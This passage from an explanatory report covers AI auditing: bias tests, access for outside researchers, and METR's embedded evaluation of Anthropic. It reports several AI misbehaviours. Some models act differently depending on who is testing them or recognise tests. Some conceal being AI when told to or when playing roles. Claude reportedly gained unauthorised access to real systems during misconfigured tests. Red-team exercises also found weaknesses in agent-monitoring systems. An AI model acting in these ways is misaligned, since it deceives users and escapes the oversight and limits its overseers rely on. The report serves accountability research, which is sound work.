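All three named companies had released new, much improved versions. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates close to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is unusually good evidence that a published test can change a product, since most audits never get a follow-up. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison included only two companies, nobody had tested them in 2017, and they may have differed from the named companies in other ways.

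The follow-up also used the same photographs as the original. A company that knew about the test could have improved its results more on these pictures of politicians, who face the camera in good light, than on ordinary snapshots. When IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photographs, it found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. An outsider can establish that the error rate fell, but usually can't tell whether the company collected better training data or adjusted a setting.

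### Résumés and hidden instructions

Language models have made paired tests cheap. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five well-known models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

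Karvonen and Marks got a different answer in the same year. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they report that several models showed little bias when the instructions were simple. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by as much as 12%, favouring women over men and black candidates over white ones. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

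So two careful studies found bias in opposite directions for black men. The most likely explanation is that the bias depends on the model and the instructions it is given, so neither result can replace a test of the system a particular employer uses. Treating either result as such a test would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe. But few outsiders could send enough invented applicants through an employer's own screening system to find a gap of 1 to 3 points.

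Karvonen and Marks could get closer to the cause of the bias because they had the weights of some of the models. They found directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them, which they could not have done through a chat window. The bias then fell below 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually below 1%.

Instructions also complicate tests of whether chatbots admit to being machines. Earlier researchers mostly wrote the questions themselves, such as "Are you a robot?" Britain's AI Security Institute instead asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would try to find out, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly, so the earlier tests covered a minority of what real users do. Across 17 text models and 6 speech models, the wording of the question and the context of the conversation mattered more than which model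 was answering. A single instruction to conceal the truth reduced the rate of honest answers to below 30%, even for the best models.

Assigning a model a profession can be enough to stop it from disclosing that it is an AI, even without an instruction to conceal this. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* describes 19,200 trials in which 16 models played various roles and answered questions about where their expertise came from. On the first question, models playing a financial adviser revealed that they were AI 30.8% of the time, while models playing a neurosurgeon did so only 3.5% of the time. A patient who talks to a clinic's chatbot can't see which role the clinic has given it, so she learns rather little about the chatbot from reading that the underlying model did well in a test of honesty.

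### Models that react to the tester

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way whoever is testing it. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published evidence against this in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. They used paired inputs, but varied the identity of the user.

Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code passes the user's e-mail address to the model. Zhong and colleagues varied that address and a short note giving the user's name and background, but kept the task the same. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. For each identity, the model was given the same hundred or so items in each of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance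 of solving a hard problem, marking another answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful.

On average the differences were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with the general public that it would act as it had just predicted. It was also 1.5 points less confident about the hard problems, and marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The differences were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5.0 points less confident in its predictions of its own behaviour, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the differences almost certainly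 arose by accident in training.

They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower for her in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But when they repeated the full study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th among the 280 identities and other people had the largest effects, so testers can't rely on a fixed list of names to avoid.

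This evidence has limits. Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot first, then expanded only the tasks in which it had shown an effect. The pilot found no effect in several tasks with clear right answers, including one about spotting cheating in transcripts. Most of the measurements were of what models predicted or judged, rather than how well they did real work.

Even so, the finding complicates testing by both outsiders and company staff. An outsider normally uses a new account and an invented name, so would miss any behaviour that appears only with real ministers or journalists. A well-known safety researcher with a company address could see more cautious behaviour than customers do. Using an invented name doesn't fully solve this, because the invented people with AI employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

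The written reasoning of newer models rarely mentions who the user is. Among older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned this in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still shifted depending on who the user was. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among newer models, at 63%. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and Anthropic gives this caution about its own audits.

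Testers disagree about how to examine models that may detect a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, replies that random samples of ordinary use can't be used to anticipate new problems. His objection is reasonable for rare dangers, which may not have happened yet. For everyday faults, conversations donated by ordinary users seem to be better evidence, because there was no tester for the model to detect. A simple fraud score doesn't have this problem, since it gives a file the same points whoever submits it.

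### Asking companies for their data

In September 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch searched Google for information about the German government. Google had said it wouldn't show AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, for news or political topics. The group easily got some anyway, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October such summaries had become less common. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* offers possible reasons, among them a complaint the group had helped send to the German regulator, but the group couldn't tell which was right.

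It then made one of the first requests under a new European right to company data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, apply to the company itself for data that is already public. For internal data, they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers".

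A vetted researcher must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure, but doesn't have to be based in the EU. The project must concern a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights, and must require data the researcher can't get in other ways. A project that covers several platforms needs a separate application for each.

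Applicants use an online portal to send their application either to the regulator in their own country for an initial opinion or directly to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Vetted researcher* explains that the regulator where the company is based always makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the company receives a formal request after an approval and can ask for changes or appeal. Mediation may follow, and the regulator can withdraw access later.

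Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes their attempt to get TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. Their team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria. They worked full time at Dutch universities but hadn't proved that they were eligible, because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the languages specified in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They don't blame the regulator much. They advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

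Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still approved none, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Twelve days before her talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but they may have meant its pending request.

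Researchers have obtained more through the route to public data, though unevenly. Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, reports figures from a tracker at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, where researchers report their own experiences. X had rejected about three quarters of the applications in the tracker, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The data companies supplied was often incomplete, as researchers found partly by comparing it with data they had scraped.

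Access to a company's internal records matters most for questions about causes. Platforms constantly run experiments that show different versions of a feature to different users, and researchers have asked for the results. The results could show how a change to a feed affected its users, for which test accounts provide only indirect evidence. Internal documents might also show what the company intended.

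Chatbots are only starting to come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function had 159.1 million EU users. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to request data from January 2027, but it is still unsettled whether the classification covers conversations that involve no web search. The benefits office isn't a platform or a search engine, so Article 40 gives nobody a right to its data. A journalist who wanted to examine its fraud scores would have to start with a public records request, as ProPublica did.

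## Surveys of who has the access and tools to inspect

Surveys and interviews show that access to AI systems is uneven. Auditors on a company's own staff can generally see what they need, while outside researchers and journalists often can't and usually have to manage with whatever access they can get. Auditors who find a fault can rarely make anyone fix it.

### What auditors lack and what they ask for

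In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They received 152 replies to a survey, 56 from people who had taken part in an audit. First-party auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine, and second-party auditors are its contractors. Third-party auditors, such as the ProPublica journalists who examined COMPAS, have no contract with the organisation.

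No first-party auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical parts of a system, but 58% of second-party auditors (contractors) and 50% of third-party auditors (outsiders) did. The sample was small, with replies from only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. Still, contractors did no better than outsiders, so a company can pay for an audit without giving the auditor enough access to do it properly.

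Of 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said that the organisations they audited would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, a more common complaint than lack of access. Four fifths of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. In Bovens's terms, auditors could question and judge an organisation, but their judgement often had no consequences.

The survey also found that few auditors could show they followed practices that many of them supported. Most (82%) favoured publishing at least some of their results or documentation, but when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 of them for a link, only four linked to any results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Although 41% called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, only two provided documents showing that they had done so. More than three quarters checked a system's accuracy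 or fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people had a good way to report harm or appeal.

Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, though they disagreed about whether the requirement should cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. The respondents work in or near auditing, so they have an interest in such a law, but they would get less business from their next two priorities, which were telling people when an automated system is making decisions about them and setting up a systematic way to report harm. A benefits applicant can't contest a fraud score she has never heard of, so being told about it may help her more than an audit report.

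They ranked official accreditation of auditors near the bottom. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nevertheless recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation.

### Plenty of checklists

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 tools. They defined "tool" broadly, including checklists and hotlines, and sorted the tools by intended audit stage, counting some at more than one stage.

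| Stage | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A fairness checklist | 184 |
| Measuring performance | Software that compares error rates between groups | 116 |
| Discovering harms | A public database of AI incidents | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | Software for scraping web pages | 42 |
| Advocacy | A hub for people fighting automated cuts to benefits | 13 |
| Getting data through the system's operator | A controlled interface to a model | 12 |
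| Communicating results | A program for visualising datasets | 2 |

A claimants' group that wanted to audit a fraud score would find 75 statements of principle in this catalogue, but much less to help it get the office's data or act on its findings. Counting tools is a crude measure, since one good tool may be enough and a campaign may need volunteers more than software. But the interviewees described the same gaps. They often built their own tools, and a journalist complained that scrapers "break all the time". A government auditor said that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and Ojewale and colleagues found no audit tool for this.

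Auditors have plenty of tools for measuring performance, but the tools aren't necessarily good. The most popular, judged by activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, was SHAP, the attribution method that can give a factor no credit even though changing it would change the score. Several interviewees doubted that the popular methods were valid.

For-profit companies had built three quarters of the tools for getting data through a system's operator, but only 19% of the tools for collecting it independently. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist said inside access could be "a trap", because the view from inside is limited and the outputs are what affect people's lives. That reasoning makes sense for a journalist trying to show that a system does harm, but it is less helpful to someone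 who needs to know the cause.

Both surveys were heavily North American and European. They also aren't fully independent of each other, because Raji helped to write both.

### The projects that researchers drop

Academic researchers who lack access often change what they study. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied models that the firm had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a model its researchers had built. Ten used open models, five used a company's interface for sending prompts automatically (an API), and two used a mixture. The sample probably exaggerates the share of company research, because the review started with papers from five AI laboratories and then added papers that cited them.

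The access researchers need depends on their question. Researchers who measure a model's behavior often need only an API, and five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on one. None of the 25 interpretability papers did, because most interpretability work involves reading or changing a model's internals. Seven of the interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access often determined which projects went ahead. One of them wanted to study how models behave after further training, but couldn't do the project without a practical way to train them.

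Even researchers who can query a model may misunderstand the results if they don't know how the company built it. Bucknall and Trager describe an investigator who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on people's ratings of its replies. After publication, the investigator received credible evidence that the developer had not trained it that way. The behaviour was real, but nobody could have discovered the mistake in the explanation from the outputs alone.

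Bucknall and Trager propose that companies offer a "research API". Researchers could see the probabilities behind each output, train the model further, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using old versions after a new release. They would also learn more about how the company trained the model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of models and their use as weapons by adversaries among the risks of third-party access. Because of such risks, Bucknall and Trager would reserve the most sensitive access for trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. They accept that this could limit what researchers can publish, already a common complaint among the auditors surveyed in 2022.

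### Who explains the model

The companies with the deepest access to their models also have the most influence over what the public hears about them. Haley Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that this should affect how people read interpretability research. Explaining a model from the inside requires its weights, and the weights of the most important models usually belong to the companies that built them. A company also earns more if customers and regulators believe that it understands and can control its model, so it has the strongest reason to say that the model is understood.

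Moller's example is an Anthropic post, with a "Try Claude" button at the top, about representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moller thinks the bias comes from the choice of questions, the emphasis and the tone, and doesn't accuse the researchers of inventing results. On this view, readers of such research absorb both the claim that the researchers have found a mechanism in the model and the claim that they should be trusted when they say the model can be governed. Evidence of the mechanism doesn't show that the researchers should be trusted about governing the model.

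One objection is that company researchers often publish bad news. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's tools weren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its most ambitious goal. Moller replies that warnings can also add to a company's authority. Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents" showed that a model could keep a hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training. This suggested that outside tests might miss such behaviour, which made people who could examine the model's internals seem indispensable. The company then published a method for detecting the behaviour from those internals.

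This answer makes Moller's argument hard to test, because if reassuring and alarming results both serve the company, no result could count against it. A more useful question is whether people with nothing to gain can check the work.

Moller also cites Bucknall and Trager to show that outsiders abandon questions that require a view of the internals. Their report supports this only partly. They found that interpretability research was *not* being held back by a lack of access to large models in 2023, because its methods only worked on small ones. The abandoned projects had more to do with further training and with abilities that only the largest models had. The argument is stronger today, now that companies use these methods on their main products and publish the results. (Moller has a stake in the matter too, having launched a publication about who gets to explain AI, though it is a tiny stake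 compared with Anthropic's.)

### What an outsider can open

Defenders of company research reply that others can check it, because the methods are published and some developers release open model weights, which anyone can download. How much a person can check depends on their skills and equipment.

Neuronpedia, a free website, requires the least access and the fewest tools. Visitors don't need to program or have a special computer. They type a sentence and see which features become active inside an open model, with a label and example passages for each. For some models, they can also strengthen a feature and see how the replies change. A language model usually wrote the labels, and newcomers may trust them too much.

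Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its own open Gemma models and released in 2024. The release spares outsiders most of the cost of training such a collection, which is expensive. Using it outside a website like Neuronpedia takes some programming and a suitable graphics card. At two bytes per weight, the smallest Gemma 2 model (2.6 billion weights) takes up about 5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. The largest (27 billion weights) takes up 54 gigabytes and needs hardware that few people have at home.

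The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the American government, lets researchers study models too big for their own machines. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte data-centre cards have together. The researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the service, which runs the model on shared machines and returns the results. The experiment can read or change activations, but the researcher has to know which ones to ask for. Orgad and colleagues write that people outside the field rarely adopt interpretability methods because using them takes a deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software.

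These resources make the reply a good one on methods. AuditBench used an open Llama model and CHIVE used Gemma, so other researchers can repeat much of that work without asking a company for access to its models' internals. The results also showed weaknesses in the tools. If a method fails on an open model where researchers know the right answer, a company that relies on the same method in private should have to explain why it works better there.

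The reply is much weaker for claims about a particular closed model. Outsiders could search Gemma for representations of emotions like those Anthropic reported in Claude, but the result wouldn't confirm or refute that Claude has them. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about the most powerful models motivate much of the research, yet outsiders often can't open those models.

There are good reasons to doubt that findings carry over from one model to another. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with some versions of a Llama model but not others, although the versions differed only in their additional training. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude reacted unusually to Amanda Askell's name, while on the open model GLM-5.2 other names had the largest effects. Model size can also matter. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of what "x" and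 "y" stand for, but the open models of 2023 could barely do it. Open models have improved enough since then to make that example out of date, but the same problem arises whenever a closed model gains an ability that open models lack. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between company staff and outsiders may grow.

A union might be able to inspect more if an employer had built its chatbot on an open model, because the union could download the same model. It still wouldn't have the employer's instructions to the chatbot or the results of any further training. The benefits applicant can't do the same, because the office keeps its fraud score private.

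### Permission to test

Anyone without access to a model's weights has to test the product, which may break the company's terms of service. Ojewale and colleagues recall that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising system with data donated by users. Facebook suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this. It backed down after the regulator said this was inaccurate.

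*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that researchers studying OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney products had lost their accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers who hear about such cases may choose safer topics or share their findings only with friends.

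Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow published rules. The rules would include reporting flaws promptly, staying away from other people's data, and keeping dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.
- A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and to offer a proper appeal when it happens. Universities or charities could decide who counts as a researcher, so that the company doesn't pick its own critics.

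One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would depend on what a person had done, so anyone who misused a model would lose its protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to tell researchers from attackers before it knows what they will do. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges.

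Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter for a safe harbour in March 2024. Companies have adopted the idea only in part. OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. At that time, Meta and Anthropic protected only conventional security research and reserved the right to decide who acted in good faith.

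In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. It is available to the company's customers, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. Its availability doesn't commit them to adopting it.

Governments have been cautious about protecting independent researchers. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and research on bias or bad advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US copyright authorities rejected a request to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI offers more protection. Companies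 that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But the code is voluntary and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, so it would not protect someone who tested a benefits office by submitting made-up claims.

### Where to send a report

A tester who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, and a company that receives a report has little incentive to warn its competitors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard report and a central office that would pass it to everyone affected, then to the public after a delay.

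In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which systems existed. They then built their own form, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. Users can send the finished report to several developers, agencies and public databases at once.

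They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and several public bodies and databases, and say several of these partners have committed to connecting their systems to it. This commits the partners only to receiving reports, which is much easier than acting on them. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The 49 experts who advised on it came from companies, universities, security bodies and policy organisations. None came from a union or a claimants' group, although the form accepts reports of harm to ordinary people as well as technical flaws.

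## Reports from auditors admitted inside AI companies

Since 2025 a few AI companies have let outside evaluators read confidential documents, question staff and, most recently, work in their offices. The best-documented case is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, at Anthropic. METR has found mistakes that readers of Anthropic's published reports could not have found, and it has said publicly more than once that Anthropic's conclusions were stronger than its evidence supported. But Anthropic chose METR for this work and removed most of the key evidence from METR's most ambitious report before publication.

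### Reviewing a company's own argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR began by reviewing these arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR said at the time that its methods would not be reliable against a developer that tried to game the review.

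In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Readers of the public report could not have noticed this, because it only summarised the results.

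METR, an independent evaluator, wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the report. It still agreed, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Someone who read only the verdict wouldn't have known that METR thought Anthropic's argument had failed.

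METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

In its next risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards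 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can't check that claim without seeing the examples.

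If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it may not stay low for long. How long it stays low depends partly on how fast the models are improving, which other METR staff were measuring at the time.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with total hours equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

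Their main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
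| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that it would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

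All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on them tracks progress in ordinary use. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which fairly summarizes the central estimate but omits the wide range around it.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate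 measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help a rival. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. A second opinion would be especially valuable given that uncertainty, but outsiders can't see the evidence, so they can't judge whether they would have reached the same estimate.

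METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

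METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

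METR also disclosed some less reassuring details about its own position. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. Saying this openly makes an auditor more trustworthy, but the auditor still has a reason to soften its criticism.

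### Faults that turn up during an inspection

Having to show records to an outsider can expose a mistake before the outsider reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

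That search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and that the missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

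METR did not find the fourth incident, and Anthropic might eventually have noticed the gap without METR. Still, this is a concrete benefit of admitting an auditor, and it doesn't depend on how much the auditor can publish.

Inspectors have also found faults directly. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Many of the auditors in the 2022 survey complained that nobody would commit to repairs, and a company's own statement that it has made them only partly answers that complaint.

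### Evaluators who stay

A review looks at a company at one moment. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a permanent arrangement in which each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not other companies followed.

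According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary outside testers, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to the people making them. This would combine access to the model with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Access to staff may be particularly important because Zhong and colleagues found that a model can behave differently depending on who is testing it.

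On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR as well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

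The comparison with banks is weak in an important respect. Bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't decline them or ask for different ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that any authority METR has over Anthropic is authority that Anthropic can revoke. The computing check that Anthropic dropped midway suggests that this is a real problem. (Bank supervision isn't a model of openness either. American regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.)

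### Who controls the report

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies still held this position on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

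Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

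The companies worry that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded teams, and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. But employees may be less candid with an evaluator if someone from the company is watching.

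The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of how a company doubled the speed of its research would help a competitor, but it would also help the public judge how soon the risks might grow. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

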